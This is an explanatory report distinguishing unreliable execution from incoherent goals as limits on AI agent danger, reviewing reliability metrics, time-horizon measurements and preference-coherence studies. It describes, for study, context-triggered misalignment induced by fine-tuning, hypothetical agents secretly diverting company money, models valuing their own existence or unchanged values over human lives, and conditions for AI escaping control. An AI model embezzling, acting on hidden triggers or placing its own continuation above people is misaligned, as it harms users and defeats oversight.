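# Unreliable execution and incoherent goals as separate limits on the danger of AI agents

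## Two ways an AI agent can fall short of a harmful goal

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, usually with software tools, to bring about a result. Much of the writing on AI risk is about what would happen if a capable agent worked towards a result that nobody wanted. Such an agent could still fail to cause harm, for at least two reasons. Its execution might be unreliable, meaning that it fails on some attempts at a task and succeeds on others. Or its goals might be incoherent, meaning that they conflict with one another or change with the situation, so that no single goal explains what it does.

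*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) names three conditions under which AI systems could escape human control: enough capability to undermine that control, a propensity to use the capability that way, and a deployment that gives the system access and opportunity. Unreliable execution is a shortfall in capability, while incoherent goals are a shortfall in propensity. An agent may have plenty of one and little of the other, so we cannot draw conclusions about agents' goals just from learning that they have become more dependable.

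### How an agent works

Most current agents are built around a language model, a program that developers train on large amounts of text and that produces text in reply to text. Surrounding software runs the model in a loop. It gives the model a task and a list of tools, and the model writes a request to use one, for instance to read a file or send an email. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defines agents in its guide for engineers, *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (an LLM is a large language model).

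*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), for example, gave models a simulated vending machine to run, with $500 in cash and a daily fee of $2. The agent looked up wholesalers, emailed them orders, set prices and sent a second agent to restock the machine. Each run lasted up to 2,000 messages.

An episode is one continuous run like this, from the first instruction to the last action. The context is everything the model receives during the episode: the instructions, any role they assign it, the task, and earlier messages and tool results. Nothing carries over to the next episode unless someone stores it and feeds it back in. Two episodes with the same model therefore differ only in context, the state of the outside world, and chance.

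A language model's output depends partly on chance. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. For each position, it computes a probability for every token it could write next, and the software then samples one, meaning that it draws a token at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore lead to different text. An operator can have the software always take the most probable token instead, but *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why answers still vary in practice. A server handles many users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which its chips add up numbers. Because the chips round as they go, a different order can give a slightly different sum, which is sometimes enough to change which of two almost equally probable tokens is chosen.

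A different token in a chat may change only the wording, but in an agent it may change a search term or account number, so that the tool returns something else and every later step builds on that. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models from 2024 and 2025 ten times each on 19 office tasks, using simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input. The agents mostly chose the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical. They varied more in the details they entered, such as dates and search terms, with an average similarity of 0.69. Variation in these details had no clear link with failure, but variation in the sequence of tools did. Agents got 90% of runs right where the sequence hardly changed between runs, and 61% where it changed more. On question-answering tasks, Mehta (2026), in *When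 Agents Disagree With Themselves*, counted between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions per ten runs of the same task.

### What it means for an agent to have a goal

In this report, a goal is an outcome that an agent's choices tend to bring about and that explains those choices. Everything an agent does warms the data centre it runs in, but that does not explain why it emails one supplier rather than another, so warming the data centre is not its goal. Saying that an agent "wants" something means only that it has a goal in this sense, not that it is conscious or has feelings. Bengio and colleagues likewise define abilities such as deception by a system's outputs and their effects.

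The definition is deliberately easy to meet. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), an essay on arguments that AI threatens human existence, describes a spectrum that starts with a thermostat, followed by a thermostat that also controls the windows. The spectrum ends with a system that takes every worthwhile opportunity to keep the room at 68 degrees, even building a mining empire to pay for it.

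Attributing a goal to something is useful because it helps predict what the thing will do. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) trace this idea to philosophers such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had a language model move one step at a time through a grid with walls to reach a marked square. The model did about as well when they reflected the grid, rotated it, or swapped the start with the finish, as one would expect if its goal was to reach the square rather than if it just had a habit of moving down and to the right. But when the grid contained a key that opened nothing, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, so even for an agent this simple, the goal of reaching the square describes its behaviour well but not perfectly.

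A misaligned goal is one that the agent's developers and users did not intend and would reject. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which training produced such a goal. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went past it to the old location. It could still find its way around, but it had learned a different goal from the one the researchers intended.

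### The clumsy agent and the switching agent

Imagine two agents, each with access to a company's bank account and the job of paying its bills.

The clumsy agent always tries to move money to an account hidden from the company's owners, whether its task is to pay a supplier or to refund a customer. It often botches the transfer by getting a digit wrong or by requesting more than the daily limit, which leads the bank to block the payment, but occasionally a transfer goes through.

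The switching agent carries out every transfer flawlessly, but it has the goal of hiding money only when its task is framed in certain ways, such as when the instructions call the work tax planning. Under any other framing, it pays the bills and makes no choices that serve the hidden account. It differs from an agent that always aims to hide money but waits until the auditors have left, because that agent has a coherent goal.

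Running the same prompt ten times shows the difference between the two agents. The clumsy agent pursues the same goal every time but gets different results. The switching agent does the same thing in every run, and changes its behavior only when someone reframes the prompt.

Both agents are plausible. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities towards a given goal, and measures it relative to what the agent is able to do. An agent can therefore be fully goal-directed and still perform a task badly, like the clumsy agent.

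In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) deliberately made a model that resembles the switching agent, although theirs answered questions and did not act. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but it gave them 4.3% of the time when the question specified the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time in response to a remark about being bored on a fishing trip. It scored as well as the original model on a standard test of truthfulness with no mention of the sea, so the training had not simply damaged it.

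This is context-dependent misalignment, meaning a misaligned goal, or at least misaligned conduct, that appears in some contexts but not others. Even with the sea in the prompt, more than nine in ten answers were harmless, so chance as well as context affected whether the misalignment showed. Repeating a prompt will therefore separate the two limits less neatly in real models than in the imaginary pair.

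A coherent goal lets an observer predict what an agent will do in contexts nobody has tried. After watching the clumsy agent at a few tasks, an observer can expect it to attempt a theft at the next one, but watching the switching agent pay a thousand invoices doesn't help predict what it will do with a tax plan. The switching agent could still be described as having a single conditional goal, to hide money if the task is tax planning and otherwise pay the bills. But with enough conditions, a description of that kind fits any behaviour, so it explains very little.

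### Four combinations

Both people and machines can have coherent or incoherent goals, and can pursue either kind reliably or unreliably. The table gives examples of people trying to save money.

| | Coherent goal | Incoherent goals |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliable execution** | Saving for a house, she moves the same sum into savings every payday and has never missed one. | He never makes a mistake with money. After a visit to his parents he saves hard; after an evening with friends he books a holiday with the savings. (The switching agent) |
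| **Unreliable execution** | She is just as set on the house, but forgets some paydays and once paid the money into the wrong account. (The clumsy agent) | His plans change with the company he keeps, and he forgets half the payments anyway. |

Both properties come in degrees, and most people and agents sit somewhere between the corners. The best-known warnings about AI describe an agent in the top left corner with a misaligned goal. In the standard example, which the AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein retells in a sceptical 2023 essay, a machine told to make paperclips overthrows governments because that helps it make more. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such systematic pursuit of a goal with nonsensical actions that further no goal, and compares the results of those actions to industrial accidents. The switching agent fits neither description well, because it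 pursues a harmful goal with complete competence only when the framing is right.

Writers use "coherence" for both properties, which tends to hide the difference between them. Backlund and Petersson use "long-term coherence" to mean lasting through a long task, as do Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026) in *MerchantBench*, whereas Sohl-Dickstein means pursuing one consistent set of goals.

### Two claims about how the limits are related

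The first claim is that improving execution need not make goals coherent. If it is wrong, the ordinary work of making agents dependable will also make their goals coherent, and both limits will weaken together. Grace supports the claim with a thought experiment about a household machine that could consist of a huge number of fixed rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north", and keep the house tidy quite dependably. Nothing in the machine would push it to become a more coherent agent or to find strange new ways to keep the house tidy. Grace also lists pressures towards coherence. Customers will pay for systems that can take an objective and work out the rest, and a system with conflicting preferences may have reason to revise them, though a clumsy revision can leave it as conflicted as before. The thought experiment shows that reliable execution without coherent goals is possible, but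 not what training produces in real agents.

The second claim is that incoherent goals need not stop execution from improving. If this claim is wrong, incoherence limits how capable any agent can become, and a very capable agent would have to be coherent. Sohl-Dickstein expects more intelligent systems to be less coherent, but concedes that they may still become more effective. Sohl-Dickstein's essay gives a rough formula in which an agent's effectiveness is its total capability multiplied by the fraction of that capability it applies coherently. If capability grows fourfold while the fraction halves, effectiveness still doubles.

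The formula is less reassuring for long tasks, where an agent that drops its goal halfway may achieve nothing. In the shortest run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best performer in Backlund and Petersson's simulation, the agent first made an execution error. It wrongly concluded that its stock had arrived and could not fill the machine. It then stopped trying to run the business, declared it closed, and tried to contact the FBI when it found that the $2 fee continued.

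## Unreliable execution: what it is and how it is measured

An unreliable agent can do a task but succeeds only on some attempts, while an agent that lacks the ability fails on every attempt. A single failed run looks the same in both cases, so a tester has to repeat the task to tell them apart.

Most benchmarks, the standard task sets used to compare models, measure only the share of tasks a model completes in one run. Suppose Agent A always succeeds at the same fifty tasks out of a hundred and always fails at the rest, while Agent B has an even chance at every task. Both score about 50%. A company could assign Agent A the fifty tasks it can do without checking its work, but it would have to check everything Agent B did.

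Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power have long treated reliability as a subject of its own. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) apply those engineers' methods to AI. They argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions in which the system will operate, and evidence from those conditions. If someone changes the prompt, the model or a tool, the evidence may no longer apply.

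### Four dimensions of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) drew on the same engineering tradition to build twelve metrics, grouped into four dimensions.

| Dimension | What it covers | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs under identical conditions turn out alike | Success or failure; mix of actions; order of actions; cost and time |
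| Robustness | Whether performance holds up when conditions change | Accuracy when tools fail; when data formats change; when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence is a guide to its results | Calibration; discrimination; a score that combines them |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm follows | Share of tasks without a violation; severity of the violations |

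Calibration is how closely an agent's reported confidence matches its success rate. A well-calibrated agent succeeds in 80% of the runs where it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is whether the agent reports higher confidence in runs that succeed than in runs that fail. "Safety" here means only that failures do limited damage.

The metric closest to unreliable execution is outcome consistency:

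$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t - 1)^2$$

T is the number of tasks, and p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at a given task. The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no result, p(1 − p), which is largest when p = 0.5. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds in half its runs of a task scores 0 on that task, and one that succeeds in 90% of them scores 0.8², or 0.64. An agent that never succeeds scores (−1)², or 1, which is the score for perfect consistency. Agent A also scores 1 and Agent B scores 0, although they have the same accuracy.

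The formula complicates comparisons between models because an agent's outcome consistency falls from 1 to 0 as it improves from never succeeding to succeeding half the time, and recovers only as the agent improves further. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways. Part of the pattern could instead come from small models failing the same tasks every time.

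They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used only the 26 airline tasks that earlier checks had found free of errors. Each agent attempted each task five times. Where a model's settings allowed it, the software always took the most probable token, so the variation between runs came mainly from the server effects that Thinking Machines described. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed data formats, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

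Reliability rose much less than accuracy over the 24 months. The overall score, an equal average of consistency, robustness and predictability, improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low for every model. Agents tended to choose similar types of action from run to run, but in a different order. They handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently. Calibration and safety improved noticeably, and the newest models broke far fewer rules. Discrimination did not improve on GAIA, and for some of the newest models it got worse.

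It is debatable how far the overall trend can be trusted, because the two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do and the researchers tested each model with only one version of the surrounding software per benchmark. They acknowledge that combining the metrics another way could give different results. They deliberately left safety out of the average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still score well.

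### How errors add up over many steps

Agents do most of their work in sequences of steps, so small differences in reliability per step can become large differences in the chance of completing the task. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of earlier steps, and any error ruins the task, then it completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ.

| Success per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
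|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | practically 0% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 61% |

By this arithmetic, an agent that is right 99% of the time at each step will fail most 100-step tasks, while one that is right 99.9% of the time will finish about nine in ten. A 50% chance of finishing 100 steps requires 99.3% accuracy per step, and an 80% chance requires 99.8%. A gain that would barely show on a test of single steps can therefore greatly improve an agent's performance on long tasks.

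Real agents often notice an error and repair it, so the formula does not hold for them. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 records of runs by three models. In one task, the agent had to create two files in a folder without being told that the folder did not exist. An agent that tried to write the files straight away got an error message, and could then create the folder and try again. The error added a step or two but did not affect the outcome.

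Suppose an agent makes an error at 1% of steps but catches and repairs nine errors in ten. One step in a thousand leaves lasting damage, so the agent finishes a 100-step task 90% of the time instead of 37%. Checking its work helps the agent as much as making a tenth as many errors would.

Agents cannot always repair their mistakes, though. Roig's agents had at most 20 rounds per task, so in a harder version with many more folders, a few failed calls could use up the rounds they needed to finish. Some actions cannot be undone, such as a payment that has already left the account. An agent can also make a mistake without triggering an error message, for example by replacing something missing with a plausible alternative or by guessing how a database is organised instead of looking. Roig saw agents do both.

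The assumption that errors are independent also fails, particularly when several agents work together. If two agents each miss one error in ten, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same error only once in a hundred. But Pan and colleagues point to experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so having a second copy of a model check the first gives less protection than it would if their errors were independent.

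### How capable agents go wrong

Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, used repeated runs to study failures by agents that are able to do the task. The data came from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times, using programs such as Gmail and Google Calendar. A task took about 20 rounds of tool use on average. Lee sorted 2,286 pairs of a model and a task by their results:

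| Result of three runs | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Failed every time | 1,485 | 65.0% |
| Mixed | 515 | 22.5% |
| Succeeded every time | 286 | 12.5% |

The 515 mixed pairs are clear cases of unreliable execution, but they account for only about 15% of all failed runs, so by this count most failures came from a lack of ability. The true share from unreliability is probably higher, because a model with a 10% chance of success will fail three runs in a row 73% of the time, and Lee's sorting would then count it as always failing.

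To find out how failed runs differed from successful ones, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs on each task, excluding runs by models from the same family as the one under study. Lee then measured each run's overlap with the list by dividing the number of tools in both by the number in either. Successful runs overlapped more than failed runs of the same model on the same task, by 0.06 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. The tendency is real but modest, as successful runs had the higher overlap in only 60% of the model-task pairs with both successful and failed runs.

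Halfway through, successful and failed runs were statistically indistinguishable. A small gap appeared at the three-quarter mark and was largest at the end. An agent's first choice of tool did not predict whether the run would succeed. Lee concludes that failed runs drift gradually away from a workable path rather than taking one wrong turn near the start.

Lee also found that after a call to a tool outside the list, the probability that the next call would also be outside it rose by 22.7 percentage points, against a baseline of 18.1%. This is evidence against a constant risk at every step, which pⁿ requires. A call outside the list is not necessarily an error, but if errors cluster in the same way, more runs will be free of errors than the formula predicts, and the runs that do go wrong will be harder to recover.

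Whether straying causes failure is less certain. An agent may use unusual tools because it has already hit an obstacle, which would also explain why the gap appears late. Lee concedes that an unobserved factor could cause both the straying and the failure, and proposes an experiment that would split runs partway through and steer only some of them back. Lee calculates that restarting the third of runs with the lowest overlap at the three-quarter mark would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%, but has not tried it.

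### How long a task agents can complete

The best-known measure of progress in execution comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. Task length is the time a skilled human takes, which is usually several times longer than the agent takes. METR runs each model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve relating the probability of success to task length. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

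A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. METR added GPT-5 to its chart in August 2025, with horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). If the risk of failure were constant per minute of human work, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, or 44 minutes for GPT-5. The measured figure is lower, probably because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so some short ones are beyond the model.

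METR's own breakdown fits this explanation. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of them, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A horizon therefore combines ability with reliability. For most tasks near GPT-5's 50% horizon, whether it succeeded depended on the task and hardly at all on luck.

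*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that risk grows steadily with task length. In its analysis of 228 of METR's tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take a human 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose again with length. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The analysis measures length in human minutes rather than agent steps, so it tests the constant-risk assumption only indirectly.

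Horizons have since grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports 50% horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. Opus 4.6's horizon is about five times that of GPT-5, which was released roughly half a year earlier. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR has few tasks long enough to test such a model. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

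The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long humans take. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) concluded that progress was still fast and was becoming harder to measure.

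Results from everyday work are more mixed. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. The six included the two that lead Epoch's index of capabilities, but none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

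In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues from company data that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives the best models of September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, which would put those estimates at about 12 and 9 minutes.

The gap is too large to dismiss, but it may not reflect unreliability. If a quarter of a company's jobs are too vague or difficult for an agent to complete at all, its success rate can never reach 80%, however short the jobs are and however reliably it does the rest. Distinguishing unreliability from inability would require repeated runs of the same real tasks, like those in Lee's data. By late 2026, agents could complete far longer tasks than a year earlier, but there was much weaker evidence that their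 reliability on tasks within their ability had improved as much.

### What the agent was trying to do

All these measures record whether the agent reached an outcome that the tester chose, but they don't show what the agent was trying to do. Even when an agent always fails, this shows a lack of ability only if the agent was trying to succeed.

If the clumsy agent were tested on paying suppliers, it would never pay them, because it would always try to send the money to the hidden account. Its success rate would be 0 on every task, so it would get a perfect score for outcome consistency, as would an agent that does not know how to make a payment. The switching agent would pay every supplier correctly and get top scores for both ability and consistency, unless the test included tax planning.

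Rabanser and colleagues do not study value alignment, which is whether an agent's goals match what people want. They warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that its user did not intend. Hägele and colleagues measure error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that varies between attempts, against a correct answer that they set. Estimating the chance of harm would also require knowing how often an agent takes up a harmful goal.

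Even the safety metrics don't distinguish mistakes from deliberate violations. In τ-bench, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. A language model read the record of each conversation and marked such errors by type and severity. An agent that miscalculated a refund would get the same mark as one that deliberately overpaid the customer by the same amount.

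## Incoherent goals: four things the phrase can mean

An agent's goals can be incoherent in four different ways. The table gives an imaginary purchasing agent for each.

| Kind of coherence | What it requires | An agent that lacks only this |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent preferences | At any one moment, the agent's choices fit a single ranking | It picks supplier A over B, B over C, and C over A. Every copy does this in every task, from start to finish. |
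| Cross-context coherence | The agent has the same goals in different episodes and kinds of task | It seeks the lowest price for every customer except schools, whose orders it always steers to one favoured supplier. |
| Within-episode coherence | The agent keeps to one goal from the start of an episode to its end | In every task, it seeks the lowest price for the first hundred messages and then works to keep the supplier happy. |
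| Agreement across copies | Copies of the agent, or repeated samples from it, have the same goal | Of ten copies with identical instructions, six seek the lowest price and four the fastest delivery. Each writes its goal in a file and follows it in all later tasks. |

An agent that changes course after a hundred messages is also reacting to a change in context, but its own work caused that change. Researchers call this goal drift. Like the clumsy agent, copies can get different results with the same goals.

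Real models can lack several kinds of coherence at once. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on poisonous fish recipes, and it was misaligned only in some contexts and, even there, only in some answers. It therefore lacked both cross-context coherence and agreement across samples.

The dispute over whether language models have coherent values is mostly about consistent preferences and cross-context coherence.

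### Choices that fit a single ranking

In this literature, a model "prefers" one outcome to another if it picks the first more often. Its preferences are transitive if, whenever it prefers x to y and y to z, it also prefers x to z. They are complete if, for any two outcomes, the model either prefers one or is indifferent. When preferences over a list of outcomes are both transitive and complete, we can give each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the model prefers x to y exactly when x has the higher number.

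Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have preferences like this. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed these to 23 models two at a time, in both orders, and asked which state of the world the model would prefer. The model had to answer "A" or "B". They then looked for the utilities that best accounted for the answers, using this formula:

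$$d = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}, \qquad P(\text{model picks } x) = \Phi(d)$$

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is how much that utility varies from one answer to the next, and Φ turns d, the gap between the two outcomes, into a probability. The model picks x 50% of the time when d is 0, 84% when d is 1, and 98% when d is 2. The formula treats disagreement between repeated answers as noise around a fixed value, so it can fit well even if copies of the model often disagree.

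Mazeika and colleagues tested for transitivity by sampling sets of three outcomes and counting cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. A model that chose at random between each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible sets of three choices are circular. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%. They conclude that models have value systems in a meaningful sense, including values their developers would not want, such as valuing the model's own existence above human well-being.

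Later work supports part of this. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models a choice between two tasks and then had them start on the one they picked. When the choice was between questions to answer, cycles were rarer in more capable models (correlation −0.67). When it was between pieces of professional work, the trend was weak (−0.25) and not statistically significant once the researchers left out models that strongly favoured the option in one position.

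A consistent ranking doesn't specify how much better one outcome is than another. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, described a person's tastes to six models and asked for dollar amounts. If a model estimates that the person would pay at most $300 for one hotel room and $200 for another, it should also estimate that the two would be equally attractive if the first cost $100 more. Across flights, apartments and hotels, the answers differed so much and so persistently that no single set of utilities could reproduce them. The models were estimating someone else's preferences, so this is evidence about their judgments of value and not directly about their goals. But it shows that numbers from one kind of question may not hold for another.

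### Making an option better by steps

Philosophers also object that fitting utilities to a fixed set of choices is too easy. A better test is whether the preferences extend sensibly to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) built such a test from the outcomes Mazeika and colleagues had used. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each outcome, making a seven-step ladder with the original in the middle. Checks removed about a third of the ladders, leaving 100. They then paired every step with the same 30 statements about other matters and asked about each pair 20 times, 10 times in each order.

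For one ladder and one comparison statement, this gives seven win rates, which are the shares of trials in which the model picked the ladder's version. The curve passes if the win rate never falls from one step to the next, a property called monotonicity. Ajayi and colleagues give these two examples:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.90 | Passes |
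| Win rate | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.90 | Fails |

In the failing case, improving the outcome from step 4 to step 5 makes the model slightly less likely to pick it over the same alternative.

Each model produced 3,000 curves. The table shows the share that passed for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with and without reasoning (writing out intermediate thoughts before answering).

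| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every size, but the mid-sized model beat the largest both with and without it. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models on the output of larger ones may make the small models' preferences more consistent, though they did not test this. The average over 16 model settings was 59.5%, and Opus 4.6 with reasoning scored highest, at 80.1%.

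One possible explanation for the failures is that neighbouring steps were too similar. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and only 9 of their original 146 ladders clearly passed an audit of whether each step changed just the intended property. Another 115 had inconclusive results and stayed eligible. But when GPT-5.4 compared two steps of the same ladder directly, it picked the better one 99% of the time. Even if all its mistakes involved neighbouring steps, it got at least 96% of those comparisons right. It could nearly always identify the better version, but often failed to apply the difference when the alternative was something else.

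The test is also strict, because a single dip fails the whole curve. A model can therefore get most steps right and still score poorly. If each of the six steps up the ladder had an independent 92% chance of keeping the order, about 61% of curves would pass, which is close to the actual average.

The test is also lenient in one way, because a model that rejects all seven versions every time passes with a flat line of zeros. That pattern can be coherent, since no improvement to a backup generator has to outweigh a cure for a disease. With reasoning, the largest GPT-5.4 passed more often, but the share of its curves with a statistically clear upward trend fell from 77% to 66%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from flatter curves rather than closer attention to how good each option is.

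Ajayi and colleagues argue that noise would affect all topics equally, whereas pass rates without reasoning ranged from 38% on personal freedom to 68% on life and species. Those two topics together had only seven ladders, so the comparison is weak evidence.

The two sets of results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Three outcomes drawn from a list of 500 usually differ a great deal, and models seldom rank them in a circle. A ladder consists of close neighbours, so a small inconsistency is enough to reverse their order. Models seem to have a rough ranking that is consistent for large differences and less consistent for small ones.

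### The same choices in a different task

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues kept the options the same and changed the task around them. Five models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose between two options as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. In a neutral condition, they got only the question. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing.

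The researchers collected over 1.2 million decisions in two experiments. In one, models compared 15 countries on six traits, including which has "better vibes" and which is more democratic. The other used 50 outcomes adapted from the list by Mazeika and colleagues, including deaths averted, sums of money, animals saved and an AI avoiding shutdown.

The broad order of the 50 outcomes was stable across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between rankings, where 1 means an identical order. Priorities such as saving a life over receiving money, and receiving money over owing it, were largely consistent. The order within a single subject changed more. On average across the models, 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing a change to an AI's own values above preventing a single death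 for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog script and for none in the other three contexts.

Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates between outcomes by fixing the utility of "no change" at zero in every context and dividing one outcome's utility by another's. If averting a death has a utility of 6 and saving a hundred dogs has a utility of 2, the exchange rate is 3. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest, so a rate of 3 in one context could be more than 7 in another. Comparing the highest and lowest of five measurements exaggerates the typical difference, since some gap would appear by chance. Between two contexts, the rate for the median pair changed by a factor of 1.55 on average.

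To see whether context mattered more than chance, they repeated the country experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with reworded prompts and with different temperatures. Temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one.

| What changed | Comparisons with a significant difference | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 22 of 60 | 37% |
| Wording | 3 of 30 | 10% |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 | 5% |

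At the usual threshold for significance, chance alone would produce a difference in about 5% of comparisons, so temperature had no visible effect. When the context changed, all five models shifted in the same direction, which would be unlikely if the changes were noise. They leaned further towards countries in the Global South when writing a vlog, and further towards the Global North in the neutral condition.

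This is good evidence that the country rankings change in a structured way. It is less direct evidence about the exchange rates, which come from a different experiment. Still, a model can evidently have orderly preferences in each context without having one set that covers them all, so a developer who tests only the neutral condition will learn about the model's preferences in only that context.

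### Whether stated preferences guide action

Economists distinguish stated preferences, or what people say they would choose, from revealed preferences, which are inferred from what they actually choose. The goals that matter for the safety of agents are closer to revealed preferences, because they explain what an agent does. A model that answers "A" to a question about nuclear war is stating a preference, since its answer doesn't change the risk of nuclear war.

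In an early comparison, *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) paired general questions with concrete scenarios. For instance, it asked models whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then put them in control of an imaginary car that could swerve away from five pedestrians and hit someone else. Small changes to a scenario often changed the choice. Wang and colleagues object that, because the car was imaginary, the experiment compares two kinds of stated preference.

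The format of a question can also make a model appear to have a preference it doesn't have. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values in the abstract with how they chose in dilemmas. When models could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, they did so at least 48% of the time. Leaving out those answers made the rankings match the models' choices in the dilemmas much better, and for Llama 3.1 405B the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. When models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, many did so often enough that the correlation fell to around zero or below. Mazeika and colleagues allowed only "A" or "B". Asking each question in both orders helps somewhat, because a model that always picks the first option is then counted as indifferent, but the model still can't answer that it depends on the circumstances.

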